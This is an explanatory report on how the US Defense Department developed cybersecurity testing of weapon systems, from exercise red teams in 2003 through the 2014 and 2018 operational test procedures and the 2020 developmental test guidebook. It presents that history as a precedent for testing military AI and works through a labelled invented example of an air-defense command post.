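# Cybersecurity Testing of US Weapons as a Precedent for Testing Military AI

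## How the US military tests weapons, and why cyber security did not fit

Cybersecurity testing of weapons means attacking a weapon system's computers and networks, with its owners' permission, to learn whether the troops who depend on it could still do their job under a real attack. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which since late 2025 has called itself the Department of War, began this testing piecemeal in the 2000s and in earnest after 2014. It added cyber attacks to its existing tests instead of building a new testing system. It had designed those tests to find out how far a missile flies, how often a truck breaks down and whether an ordinary crew can hit its target. The cyber experience is a useful precedent for artificial intelligence (AI), which now gives test officials a similar problem because the behavior of an AI-enabled system can depend on things that those older tests hold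 fixed or leave out.

### Developmental and operational test

A new weapon goes through developmental test while engineers are still designing and building it. They compare the system and its parts with the written specifications and look for faults while the design can still change. Operational test mostly comes later. Representative troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, and the testers observe whether a unit equipped with it can do its mission. The Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, matched the two kinds of test to two systems engineering terms in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). Developmental test corresponds to verification, which checks whether the system meets its requirements, and operational test corresponds to validation, which checks whether it does what people wanted it for. For example,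 a radio that reaches its specified distance at a test center meets that requirement, but it could fail validation if a platoon cannot keep it charged.

*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes a traditionally strict order for testing aircraft. An aircraft that fails developmental test goes back to the engineers. One that fails operational test goes back to developmental test, and one that passes goes to the units that will fly it.

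Developmental tests take place largely at the military services' own test centers, which work closely with the program office, the organization that buys and manages the system. Operational test agencies run the operational tests. The services keep these agencies separate from the program offices so that the office buying a system does not also judge it. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's current policy on operational tests, allows a contractor's employees to take part only in the roles they would fill when the system is deployed.

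Funding for testing is less independent than the testers' conclusions. The program manager must budget for most of the testing, leave time in the schedule to fix whatever the testers find, and have the resources ready 30 days before a formal test event begins. Adding a new kind of test therefore requires program offices to pay for finding problems that they must then pay to fix.

An operational test supports three judgments. Congress named two of them when it defined operational test, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". A system is effective if a unit equipped with it can accomplish its missions. It is suitable if troops can keep it working and use it safely, which brings in reliability, availability and training. The third judgment is whether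 the system is survivable. DoD breaks that one into stages: how easily an enemy can get at the system, what the attack damages, whether the crew comes through, and how quickly the unit can resume its critical functions. (For weapons there is also lethality, which matters little to this subject.)

These are not formalities, as shown by the tallies below from the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The abbreviation also refers to the director's office.

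| Judgment | Systems that earned it, fiscal 2025 | Systems that earned it, fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The yearly figures cover too few systems to support strong conclusions. If the long-run rate of 53 percent still held, a year with four or fewer effective systems out of eleven would occur about one time in five. Some of the systems that fell short were partly effective, and in ten of its 28 system evaluations the office had too little data to reach one or more of the judgments. The nine-year column is more reliable. Over those nine years, about half of the systems fell short on effectiveness and more than two thirds on survivability.

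### The operational test director

Congress created the office of the operational test director in 1983 and insulated it from pressure. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any dismissal to both Houses. The director is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and may report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. But the same section of the U.S. Code bars the director from being given any responsibility for developmental testing beyond offering advice. The official best placed to insist on a new kind of test therefore had authority only over the late tests, when design flaws are expensive to fix.

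Within operational testing, the director has considerable powers. Under the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the director has approved the plans in writing, including the level of funding. When the testing ends, the director must report on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and, in identical form, the defense committees of Congress, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a plain-language summary of the law last updated in September 2026.

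The director can reject a bad test and report a bad result to Congress, but cannot stop the purchase of a bad weapon, because others make that decision. A major program must complete its initial operational test before it can go beyond low-rate production, but the weapon does not have to do well in the test.

DOT&E rarely refuses a test plan. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 master plans or test strategies and 87 individual test plans, and turned down one of each. In both refusals, the program had not set aside enough resources to check the simulations its evaluation relied on. Refusals may be rare because program offices fix their drafts before submitting them, or because the director prefers negotiating to refusing. The counts don't show which, but the office says it commonly approves documents with conditions attached. It is more critical of testing that has already been done. Of the 26 evaluations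 in which it judged the testing itself, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The causes of the shortfalls included test articles that differed from the systems going to the troops, and ranges that could not support realistic operations.

This scrutiny covers only the programs on the oversight list, which had 173 systems on 30 September 2025. Programs are listed for their cost, for the interest that Congress or the department has in them, or for their importance to a combat mission. The central planning document for each program is the test master plan, in which the program office sets out the objectives, measures, schedule and funding of every test phase. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), DoD's school for the people who buy its equipment, explains in *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* that the director must approve this plan if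 the program is on the list.

### Opponents in the older tests

Weapons tests included simulated enemies before they covered cyber attacks. The operational test director took over realistic tests of whether systems survive enemy fire in about 1995, and in 1999 the Defense Department set up a Center for Countermeasures to study how adversaries might defeat American weapons. The stand-ins for the enemy are often elaborate. The Navy flies a supersonic target, the GQM-163, and a subsonic one, the BQM-177, at its ships in place of anti-ship missiles, and it has used a crewless ship to evaluate close-in defenses. Aggressor aircraft play enemy fighters, while on the ground, emitters imitate hostile radars and jammers attack radio links and satellite navigation.

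The US military tests weapons against an opponent defined in advance. Intelligence agencies describe what an enemy missile can do, and the approved description is called a validated threat. Engineers then find or build something that flies roughly the same way, and testers launch it at the system being tested under conditions they choose. They can repeat the test several times and compare the results.

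This approach has never worked perfectly. DOT&E reported in 2026 that the GQM-163 still could not fly some of the evasive maneuvers and steep dives of the missiles it represents, and that recent programs for shipboard electronic warfare had only two threat models validated by the intelligence community. The Defense Science Board observed that programs set their requirements against the current threat but sometimes reach their final operational test years later, when the threat has changed. These are shortages of money, time and information, and the testers would know how to use a better target if they had one.

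In 2014 the operational test director issued a procedure that treated cyber attack, like missiles and jammers, as a threat a unit had to be able to fight through. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020), the director required cyber testing during operational test, with representative users in a representative environment that could include network defenders and the help desk. The 2024 rulebook lists cyber alongside kinetic, electromagnetic, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and in fiscal 2025 cyber was the non-kinetic threat that testers used most often. DoD also runs a separate security authorization process, in which an official accepts a system's security risk and lets it operate, but DAU's guidance treats that as a possible entry condition for cyber testing and not as a substitute.

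Cyber security belonged on the list in principle but fit poorly in practice, because resistance to hackers is a different kind of quantity from most of what testers had learned to measure.

### Properties that depend on an adversary, and on data

A truck's weight does not depend on who measures it. An aircraft's range is harder to measure because it varies with load, altitude, speed and wind, but testers can list those conditions, vary them deliberately and publish the range for each. Nobody chooses the wind to make the aircraft perform badly, and the results hold until somebody changes the aircraft.

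How long a lock holds depends on who attacks it. A teenager with a screwdriver gives up after ten minutes, a locksmith opens the same lock in one, and a burglar who has practiced on that model may need a few seconds. The lock's resistance is an adversary-dependent property, meaning that its measured value depends on the skill, knowledge and effort of an opponent who chooses the conditions.

The result of testing such a property means little without a description of the burglar. A break-in shows that the lock has a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that this burglar did not find a way in with the tools and time he had, and a better burglar may find one the next day.

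The outcome of a cyber attack depends on the adversary much more than the outcome of a missile attack does. An enemy chooses which missile to fire at a ship and when, but physics limits what the missile can do, and intelligence agencies can describe much of the rest beforehand, so testers can use a target drone in its place. A cyber attacker often exploits flaws in the particular system under test, including flaws that nobody on the defending side knows about. Testers cannot build a surrogate for an attack that depends on a flaw nobody has found. They need skilled people to look for such flaws, and the result then depends on those people and the time they had, as well as on the system. In its statement of needs, DOT&E accordingly asks above all for more trained testers and fully staffed teams of attackers for cyber survivability, while for missile defense it asks for better targets.

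AI adds another kind of quantity, which can change without any action by an enemy. Suppose developers train an image classifier, software that sorts pictures into categories, to pick out military trucks, using only pictures taken in summer. It may do very well on new summer pictures, but its accuracy may fall sharply on pictures of the same trucks under snow, even though no one has tried to fool it and the software has not changed. Accuracy is a data-dependent property, meaning that its value depends on both the training data and the data the system meets in use. A test score for the classifier is incomplete without a description of the test pictures and how closely they resemble what the classifier will see in the field.

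The National Academies committee called it "a certainty" that AI models in the field will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. It concluded that testing has to continue after fielding, with repeated retraining and retesting. That conflicts with a process in which a weapon passes its operational test and moves on to the troops. The committee wrote that the Air Force's established test processes, which clearly separate developmental from operational test, "consequently fail" when testers apply them to AI and software. That claim is stronger than the evidence the committee offers. It makes a persuasive argument about how models need upkeep and reports what Air Force test leaders told it, but it gives no record of AI tests that went wrong.

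One system can also have both properties. An enemy who learns how the truck classifier works might paint his trucks to defeat it, and its accuracy would then depend on the enemy's ingenuity as well as on the training pictures.

When DoD told organizations that were used to flying drones at ships to have hackers attack the ships instead, it began to find out how well a testing system built for one kind of property could measure another.

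## From compliance checks to a simulated attacker, 2003 to 2014

Operational testers used hackers in military exercises before they used them regularly in weapons tests. In the appropriations bill for fiscal 2003, Congress directed the services and the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as transport) to evaluate their information assurance and interoperability during major exercises. Information assurance was DoD's term at the time for protecting information and networks, and interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange data.

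The operational test agencies had to help, along with the services' information warfare centers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks. The operational test director had to report progress every year. DOT&E acknowledged that evaluating equipment already in service was a change for an office that judged new weapons, but compared the job to its earlier checks of whether military computers could handle the year 2000. By fiscal 2004, according to DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*, DoD had set aside $156 million for the evaluations through fiscal 2009. The work later became the Cyber Assessment Program.

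The test agencies built a cycle around each exercise. They engaged a red team about nine months beforehand. About three months later, a blue team openly examined the command's networks and told the commander what was wrong with them. A green team then helped the command's staff understand and fix the problems. During the exercise, the red team attacked while the staff tried to carry on, and observers recorded how well the staff protected their systems, detected the intruders, reacted and restored service. In fiscal 2004, six exercises went through the whole cycle and another twelve had only the blue and green teams.

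The assessors rated a command's protection by the strongest attacker it could keep out. Tier 1 meant amateur hackers with few resources, Tier 2 meant skilled hackers with an agenda and perhaps a sponsor, and Tier 3 meant experts backed by a nation state. The scale rated security relative to an attacker ten years before the 2014 procedure. DOT&E found a strong correlation between a command's tier and its willingness to face a red team, which it attributed to commands preparing harder when they expect an attack. The evidence for this was thin because commanders chose whether to take part, so the willing ones may have had better networks to begin with, and because DOT&E had extrapolated the value for commands that stayed out.

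Exercises also restricted the attackers. Commanders hold exercises to train their staffs, and DOT&E reported in the fiscal 2006 edition of *Information Assurance*, its yearly chapter on the subject, that ground rules usually kept red teams from doing anything that might harm the network or disrupt the training. A red team that broke into a headquarters was also attacking a mix of old and new equipment run by one particular staff, so the commander could learn a good deal from the attack, but a program office learned less about the radio or radar it was buying.

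### Six steps for weapons programs

DOT&E had a separate information assurance policy, dating from 1999, for equipment still in procurement. In fiscal 2004 it reported that an update was in final coordination, and it reported the same two years later. It issued a new policy in November 2006 and replaced that one in January 2009.

The 2009 procedure had six steps, which Nadeau (2010), in *Implementation of Defense Test & Evaluation in a Net-Centric World*, a briefing by an Army general, listed roughly as follows:

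1. Decide whether the policy applies to the program.
2. Make an initial review of the program's information assurance.
3. Assess the information assurance risk to decide what the operational test needs.
4. Evaluate the system's vulnerabilities in operation.
5. Evaluate how well the unit protects the system, detects an attack, reacts to it and restores what it has lost.
6. Evaluate whether the unit can continue operating when the system is down.

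Nadeau called steps 1 to 3 procedural, so the testing began with step 4. The test agencies had already used a six-step process on ten major systems in fiscal 2008, according to that year's edition of DOT&E's *Information Assurance*, which suggests that the 2009 memo revised an existing method. The revision put more weight on steps 5 and 6. DoD's security authorization process concentrated on design and on preparing to keep intruders out, while DOT&E wanted operational tests to cover what happened after an intruder got in. At least fifteen programs had begun to plan their tests this way by the end of fiscal 2009, including the Patriot missile, the Global Hawk drone and the F-15E fighter.

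The people who wrote requirements and built equipment still thought in terms of compliance, which Nadeau listed among the Army's main difficulties. Officials asked for systems that were "net-ready", meaning able to exchange data over military networks, when they should have asked for systems whose users could fight through a network attack. He described the measures of net-readiness as "compliance-based checklists, open to individual interpretation". Developers aimed for a certificate, although the officials who decide on production were supposed to consider whether the equipment was effective, suitable and survivable.

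In fiscal 2008, DOT&E reviewed its cyber assessments of weapons programs and found that operational tests often gave very limited data about how units coped with attacks. Many tests lacked the firewalls and intrusion detectors that would protect the system in service, and assessors were only starting to develop measures of how an attack affected a mission. The fiscal 2009 edition of DOT&E's *Information Assurance* reported that many exercises still simulated the effects of attacks or covered them only in a tabletop discussion, which gave assessors no data about the systems. The red teams also generally worked with less skill and for less time than DOT&E expected of a leading nation state.

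Some program offices thought the 2009 memo required them to put off cyber testing until the initial operational test. Gilmore, the operational test director, corrected them in DOT&E's *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010). He wanted the tests done as early as possible once the system was on its operational network, and the results shown immediately to everyone involved. He let programs substitute a penetration test from the previous year, even one by another organization, as long as the test agency could tell what threat the testers had imitated and whether they had done it adequately. Gilmore did not explain why he chose a year, but some limit makes sense because software changes and attackers learn.

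When choosing an attacker under the 2010 memo, testers also had to consider the other systems on the network. If any were more important or held more sensitive information than the system being tested, testers had to plan the attack for the most demanding of them. A logistics computer might therefore face an attacker capable of threatening a connected command system. This was sensible because an intruder can use a poorly defended machine to reach a better defended one. A program's test master plan had to name the red team it needed and the threat that the team would imitate.

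DOT&E issued another memo in February 2013, whose title covered all test and evaluation, no longer just operational test. In its chapter for that fiscal year, *Information Assurance and Interoperability*, DOT&E argued that testers of new equipment had to find vulnerabilities earlier and get them fixed.

### The memo of August 2014

On 1 August 2014, Gilmore replaced the six steps with two phases, a cooperative assessment and an adversarial assessment. In DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), he told the heads of the operational test agencies to include cyber attackers in their tests "with the same rigor as other threats". The document's five attachments list the data to collect and the questions a test plan must answer.

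Gilmore defined the system to include its users and maintainers, their training and their tactics, so the test covered people as well as computers. The environment included administrators, network defenders, attackers, and other systems that exchange data with the one under test. A command post's results could therefore depend on whether its crew responded to an alarm and how alert its administrators were, as well as on how well its software was protected.

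The procedure covered every program on the director's oversight list whose system could send or receive digital information, including weapons. Even a system that was not on a network needed cyber testing if somebody could load data into it with a USB stick. Any system with a two-way connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both phases. For other systems, the test agency examined the design and proposed a level of testing, which DOT&E approved case by case. Programs that delivered frequent software upgrades did not have to repeat every test each time. The test agency assessed the risk of each delivery, considering earlier results and known weaknesses, and proposed how much testing it needed. Gilmore encouraged but did not require the agencies to use the same procedure for programs that were not on his list.

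He could enforce the procedures through his authority over test plans. He said he would judge the adequacy of a program's cyber testing by whether it followed these procedures, and would approve or reject master plans and test plans on that basis. A plan had to identify the threat, the team and the funding, and state where the test would differ from real conditions.

Gilmore required an adequate test to gather enough data to identify all of a system's significant vulnerabilities and their effect on the mission. Testers can aim for this, but finding nothing more does not prove that they have found everything. In practice, adequacy had to mean that a competent team had looked in the right places for long enough.

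#### Separate from security authorization

Most of these systems already needed security authorization, then called certification and accreditation. DoD had rewritten the rules for it in March 2014 as the Risk Management Framework. Gilmore's procedure required operational testing whether or not a system had been authorized. A program's master plan had to state whether the system would be authorized before operational testing began and, if not, why.

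Compliance checks and simulated attacks test different things. A system might meet every requirement on paper and still fail if its defenders cannot recognize an intrusion or its crew does not know how to work without the system.

Officials in the two processes need each other's information. Under the 2014 procedure, test agencies sent their results to program offices, and also to the accrediting authorities if the testers had found problems serious enough to require changes or a retest. But some program offices kept treating authorization as a substitute for testing. Standard (2021) listed excuses that the operational test agencies had heard for avoiding cyber tests, including that the program already had its authority to operate.

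### The cooperative assessment

In the cooperative assessment, a team of vulnerability and penetration testers examines the system with its owners' knowledge and help. They read the documents, inspect the equipment, interview staff, scan the system with automated tools, test its passwords and try to exploit some of the weaknesses they find. The assessment should take place where the system is normally used, with representative operators and administrators present. The team can do this work during developmental testing if conditions are realistic enough and DOT&E agrees beforehand.

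Gilmore set the minimum data that testers had to collect, beginning with sixteen compliance items. Each item is tied to a security control published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. The testers check, for example, that users have only the access they need, that staff have changed default passwords and installed security patches, that somebody reviews the audit logs, and that the unit has backups and a plan for restoring the system from them. At least twelve of the sixteen items concern protection and only one concerns restoring service, so a system could have a good compliance record and still leave its crew unable to recover from a successful attack.

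The other data describe weaknesses that the team discovers for itself. For each one the testers record a standard severity code, the part of the system it affects and what it implies for protection, detection, reaction and restoration. Whenever they try to get into the system or increase their access, they record:

- the technique and the tools;
- the starting point, inside or outside the system;
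- whether the attempt succeeded;
- how long it took;
- how difficult it was.

They also count the passwords they tried to crack and the ones they cracked, and note why those were weak.

The difficulty grades indicate the training and resources an attacker would need to use a technique. Low means no formal training or material support, medium means some of both, and high means state-of-the-art training and ample resources, such as a nation state would have. These grades resemble the tiers of 2004, but testers now applied them to each technique. A report could therefore distinguish a system that an amateur could enter in ten minutes from one that took an expert a week, instead of recording both simply as penetrated.

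A cooperative assessment also saves time. The testers can share what they find so that the program office can fix it before the adversarial assessment, and the red team can use the results in place of some of the reconnaissance that might take a real attacker months. The red team's added knowledge makes the adversarial assessment a harder test of the system, although the program office may already have fixed some of the weaknesses.

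### The adversarial assessment

In the adversarial assessment, a unit tries to carry out a representative mission while a red team attacks the system. An operational test agency runs the assessment with an NSA-certified team. Neither the program office nor the contractor that built the system plays the attacker. The red team must represent a validated threat and try several routes into the system. It tries to damage the mission as well as show that it can gain access.

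Gilmore also wanted tests to include realistic defenders. Alongside the unit's own operators and administrators, these included the network defenders who would support it from elsewhere, such as the higher-level organizations that monitor many military networks. In 2008, many operational tests lacked the firewalls and intrusion detectors needed to judge a unit's defenses. With the outside defenders taking part, testers could see whether somebody at a distant center noticed the intrusion and whether the warning reached the crew in time.

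The minimum data cover the attack from entry to recovery. Observers record what the attackers did, where they started, how difficult each action was, how long it took and whether it succeeded. They also record how long the defenders took to detect each intrusion, how they detected it, how they responded and how long they took to mitigate it once detected. The last measure is the time taken to restore the mission capability after each degradation.

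The last item on the list is the mission effect. Gilmore required the test agencies to express it, where they could, in the measures they already used to judge effectiveness. An air-defense unit that normally reports the share of targets it engages also reports that share when under cyber attack. For a supply system, the measure might be the number of orders staff complete in a day. Using existing measures was probably the most important choice in the procedure, because it let a commander with no knowledge of computers compare the damage from a hacker with the damage from a jammer. It also meant the testers did not have to invent a score for cyber security.

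When an attack would be dangerous or would interfere with real operations, testers can measure its effect in a simulation, a closed copy of the network or a cyber range (an isolated network built for practicing attacks), provided that DOT&E approves the substitute as realistic. If none of these is possible, independent experts estimate whether the effect would be minor, major or severe. These estimates are much weaker evidence than a measured drop in performance, since two experts can disagree about where "major" begins.

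Gilmore also wanted the assessment to show how a system's vulnerability varied with the attacker's experience. In effect, he was asking for a curve of mission harm against attacker skill. One team in one test can supply only a few points on that curve. Those points are still useful if the testers make clear how few they are, because a decision maker can then see, for example, that the system held against moderately skilled attackers and that nobody tried anything more difficult.

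### White cards

A white card is a simulated event that the test staff introduce in place of a real attack. They might tell the operators that a server has failed, and the operators then have to act as if it had. Gilmore allowed white cards only when necessary, either because the system was too fragile or too important to current operations for the red team to carry out an attack, or because the red team could not get into the system but the testers still wanted to see how the unit would respond to a break-in.

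Staff use a white card to announce an intrusion instead of carrying one out. This lets testers measure part of the response, but it does not show whether an attacker could have managed the intrusion or whether the defenders would have noticed it. Gilmore's data list reflects this limit, with entries for white cards under reaction and restoration but none under protection or detection. If a report combined white card results with those of real attacks, readers would find it hard to tell which stages the testers had observed.

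### An invented command post

This example and its numbers are invented. An air-defense command post collects radar reports and assigns missile batteries to incoming aircraft and missiles. It is required to engage at least 70 percent of the threats in a standard raid. Before the adversarial assessment, the crew faces 40 simulated threats with no cyber attack and engages 32 of them, or 80 percent.

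The cooperative team has already examined the post and found 13 of the 16 compliance items in order. The crew had not changed some default passwords, one group of computers had missed its security updates, and nobody was reviewing the audit logs. Starting from a connection that maintenance staff use, a tester got into a server in three hours using a technique of medium difficulty. The program office changes the passwords and installs the updates but does nothing about the logs.

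Some weeks later, the red team attacks during a simulated raid and gets in by another route at 9:00. At 9:30 the crew's display starts to lose some of the incoming threats. An administrator detects the intrusion at 9:45, the defenders contain it at 10:15, and the display is working normally again by 11:30. Between 9:30 and 11:30 the crew faces another 40 simulated threats, similar to the earlier ones, and engages 20.

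| Phase | What the testers record | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Compliance items in order | 13 of 16 |
| Cooperative | Starting point, time and difficulty of the successful technique | Maintenance connection, 3 hours, medium |
| Adversarial | Time to detect | 45 minutes after entry |
| Adversarial | Time to mitigate | 30 minutes after detection |
| Adversarial | Time to restore | 120 minutes after the display began to fail |
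| Adversarial | Mission effect | Share of threats engaged fell from 80 to 50 percent |

The three times add up to 195 minutes, but only 150 minutes passed between the break-in and full recovery. The times overlap because the time to restore starts when the attack begins to harm the mission, which in this case was before anybody had detected the intruder.

The cooperative assessment identifies three specific problems that the program office can correct, but it does not show whether they matter to air defense. The adversarial assessment shows that they can. In two hours the crew failed to engage 20 threats, compared with the eight it would have missed at its normal rate. The earlier finding about the logs helps explain the 45 minutes, though it does not prove that the logs were the cause. A red team alone might have produced the same drop in performance but left the program office with only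 one route to close.

If the 80 engagements were independent, a standard 95 percent interval for the drop of 30 percentage points would run from about 10 to 50 points. With only ten threats in each condition, the same percentages would mean eight engaged against five, and a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in six even if the attack had made no difference. Larger raids make the estimate more precise, but only for this attack. All 40 threats in the attack condition came during one intrusion by one red team. A different team might have got in sooner, done more damage or found no way in at all, and the interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

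The period over which the testers calculate the loss also matters. If simulated threats arrive evenly during an eight-hour watch, and performance falls from 80 to 50 percent for two of those hours, the average for the watch is 72.5 percent, which meets the 70 percent requirement. But an enemy who can disrupt the command post for two hours will presumably launch missiles during those hours, so the 50 percent figure is the right one for survivability.

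Suppose instead that the post is also defending a real base, and the safety staff do not allow the red team to interfere with the display. At 9:30 the test staff hand the crew a white card stating that the display has failed, and the crew switches to its backup procedures. The testers can still measure how long recovery takes and, if they turn off the display in a copy of the system, the share of threats engaged. But they have no evidence that an attacker could cause the failure, and the results no longer include the 45 minutes.

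Gilmore said he would use the cyber results, in part, to determine whether a system was effective, suitable and survivable. His procedure set no pass mark, so the evaluator has to decide what the results mean for survivability. The results correspond fairly well to the stages DoD now uses to judge it. The starting point, time and difficulty of the attack show how easily an enemy can get at the system. The lost engagements show the damage, and the 120 minutes show how quickly the unit resumes its critical functions.

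In the invented case, a reasonable evaluator could report that the command post is effective without a cyber attack and is not survivable against an attacker of medium skill. The report must specify the attacker's skill because, if only a leading intelligence service could have used the successful technique, the same drop to 50 percent would support a different conclusion, perhaps that the post is survivable against most enemies and needs protection from a few. If the red team had failed to get in, the evaluator could report only that the post had resisted that team for the length of the test.

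### The changes of 2016 and 2018

In DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016), Gilmore listed what testers still could not do well two years after he set out the procedure. Most of the standard tools worked on ordinary computer networks, but aircraft and vehicles also carry internal data links that do not use internet protocols, and Gilmore called the ability to test those rudimentary. He wanted better methods for testing industrial control systems, which run machinery on bases, ships and aircraft, because careless testing can damage them. He also wanted testers to be able to imitate attacks that arrive by radio, radar or sonar, and attacks designed for a particular weapon. For these, he recommended that people who had designed or operated the system work alongside the test team.

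He also tightened the rules for testing. Every device in the system was in scope unless the testers gave a specific safety or operational reason for leaving it out, and each omission counted as a limitation of the test. The people running the system, with their training, habits and passwords, were always in scope. The adversarial team had to be free to find new ways in, and could not simply repeat the weaknesses the cooperative team had listed.

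Years of testing had shown that a determined attacker will eventually obtain somebody's credentials, but a red team in a short test may spend most of its time trying. Gilmore therefore told the test agencies to give the team credentials at the start or to extend the test until the team could find its own. Giving the team credentials leaves more time to examine the harm an intruder can do, but it provides less evidence about how hard it is to get in, so the testers should report the result as the outcome for an attacker who already has a password.

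Gilmore also gave instructions that improved the measurement of detection. The 2014 procedure required testers to record detection times in the adversarial assessment, and he now wanted them to assess detection in the cooperative one too. During the adversarial assessment, the team was to begin with the activity that was hardest to notice and gradually become more obvious. If defenders missed the first three attempts and caught the fourth, the testers would have an idea of how conspicuous an intruder had to be to get caught. Starting with an obvious attack would put the defenders on alert and spoil the measurement of the quieter ones.

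Test agencies now had to deliver all their data to DOT&E within 60 days of the end of a test. They also had to report every confirmed vulnerability, even if the program had already fixed it. This gave the director a record of the vulnerabilities testers had found as well as those that remained when they finished.

Robert Behler, the next director, replaced the 2014 procedure in April 2018. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018) kept the two phases and incorporated the 2016 priorities, along with separate instructions on certifying red teams and testing financial systems for fraud. DoD cancelled it in 2024.

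The most visible change was that the compliance list disappeared. In 2009 the assessors in the exercise program had expanded their core compliance measures from 32 to 46. The 2014 procedure for weapons programs had sixteen, and the 2018 version had none. Federal News Network noticed that the 2018 version didn't even contain the word "compliance". Behler told its interviewer that he did not want testers to assume a system could do its mission under cyber attack because it had passed every compliance check. His argument is a good one, but checking the same sixteen items on every system let testers compare systems and easily see whether a program had neglected the basics. Without the list, they depend more on the cooperative team's judgment about what to examine.

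Behler also told testers and program managers to examine the supply chain. A weapon's main contractor buys components and software from many other companies, and Behler suspected that some of them had lower security standards. He called the supply chain the possible "soft underbelly" of a weapon's cybersecurity.

The revision put more emphasis on continuing to operate after a successful attack. Behler assumed that testers could not examine everything and that an enemy would sometimes get in, so a system had to be resilient and able to recover. The four functions of protecting, detecting, reacting and restoring became three attributes, which DOT&E's later guidance for writers of test master plans, *Cybersecurity OT&E*, calls prevent, mitigate and recover. The guidance recommends testing every system against an advanced cyber threat. It also advises test agencies to leave enough time between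 the two assessments for the program to fix what the cooperative team finds, but not so much that the findings go out of date.

Testers could still use white cards to get around restrictions on a test, and programs had to explain in their master plans how any restriction would affect the test's realism. The cooperative assessment no longer had to be a single event, so a program could combine results from several tests if together they covered all the required data.

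Gilmore had required the procedure for systems on the oversight list and encouraged its use elsewhere. Behler's 2018 memo extended it to cybersecurity in all of the department's operational testing, and Inside Defense quoted him as saying that his office would consider whether programs had followed it when judging the adequacy of all operational tests. But the director's power to approve plans still applied only to programs under oversight. Another excuse Standard presented in 2021 was that the memo was only a recommendation and that programs outside the oversight list did not have to comply.

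The number of programs undergoing cyber tests seems to have grown mostly before these revisions. The test agencies applied the six steps to ten systems in fiscal 2008. Testing covered more than 40 systems in fiscal 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Much of that testing must have followed the older rules, because the fiscal year ended only two months after Gilmore signed his memo. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E monitored more than 70 cyber tests on 38 programs. The new procedure changed what testers did and recorded, but these counts, which use slightly different categories, do not suggest that it brought in many more programs.

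Behler was already dissatisfied with the timing of the tests. He told Federal News Network that he did not expect there ever to be a single point when developers finished a system and handed it to the operational testers. He wanted to test in realistic conditions during development, and to automate the search for vulnerabilities because the department would never have enough skilled people to do it by hand.

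## Extending cyber tests to development and to fielded weapons, 2015 to 2021

Behler wanted realistic cyber tests earlier, but by law the operational test director can only advise on developmental testing. The developmental testers had to devise their own method, persuade program offices to pay for it, and get the cooperation of the contractors, who do much of the early testing. Weapons already in service were also a problem, because many had finished their operational tests before the 2014 procedure existed.

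### Why a late finding costs more

In the invented air-defense command post, a tester reached a server through a connection that maintenance staff use. While the post is still a design, an engineer can move that connection to a separate network by changing a drawing. Once there is a prototype, someone has to rewire it and repeat any tests the new wiring might affect. By the operational test, the contractor may already be building posts in small numbers, so the fix means changing every delivered post, the manuals and the training. If the contract never required a separate network, the contractor can also ask for more time and money.

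The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its 2021 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* states that building in protection from the earliest stages is typically easier, cheaper and more effective than adding it late.

Late discovery also makes the operational test less useful. Suppose the post has 24 weaknesses that an attacker could use, and the red team has time to find six. The program office fixes those, and the troops receive a post with 18. If developmental testers had already removed 16 of the 24, the red team would have started with eight. Even if it found only three, because the easy ones were gone, the troops would receive a post with five. In a real test nobody knows the starting number, but a red team that spends its time on default passwords has less time for flaws only an expert would notice.

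### The guidebook and its six phases

Developmental testers were unhappy with their methods before the 2014 procedure appeared. In *DoD Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, a briefing prepared with support from both Pentagon test offices, Christensen (2014) called the existing processes ineffective and argued that testing, security engineering and authorization had to support one another. DoD responded with a guidebook, first issued on 1 July 2015, with a second edition in April 2018. The latest revision is the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020).

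The guidebook divides cyber testing into six phases. The first four belong to developmental testing, and the last two are the cooperative and adversarial assessments of 2014.

In **Phase 1 (understand the requirements)**, a working group of testers, engineers and program staff determines what the system has to withstand. It draws on users' requirements, the security controls the system needs for authorization, and intelligence about likely attackers. The group then plans the tests, mainly producing a test strategy and a set of measurable requirements. If the command post's specification asks only for a "secure display", the testers can object before the contractor designs it.

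In Phase 2, analysts map the attack surface, which is every point at which an outsider or a disloyal insider could get data into a system or interfere with it. For the command post, it would include the radar links, the maintenance connection, USB ports and software updates. The analysts also break the air defense mission into tasks, trace each task to the equipment that performs it, and mark the parts the crew cannot do without. Then they follow possible attacks step by step from the entry point to those parts and write short scenarios, called threat vignettes, for the testers.

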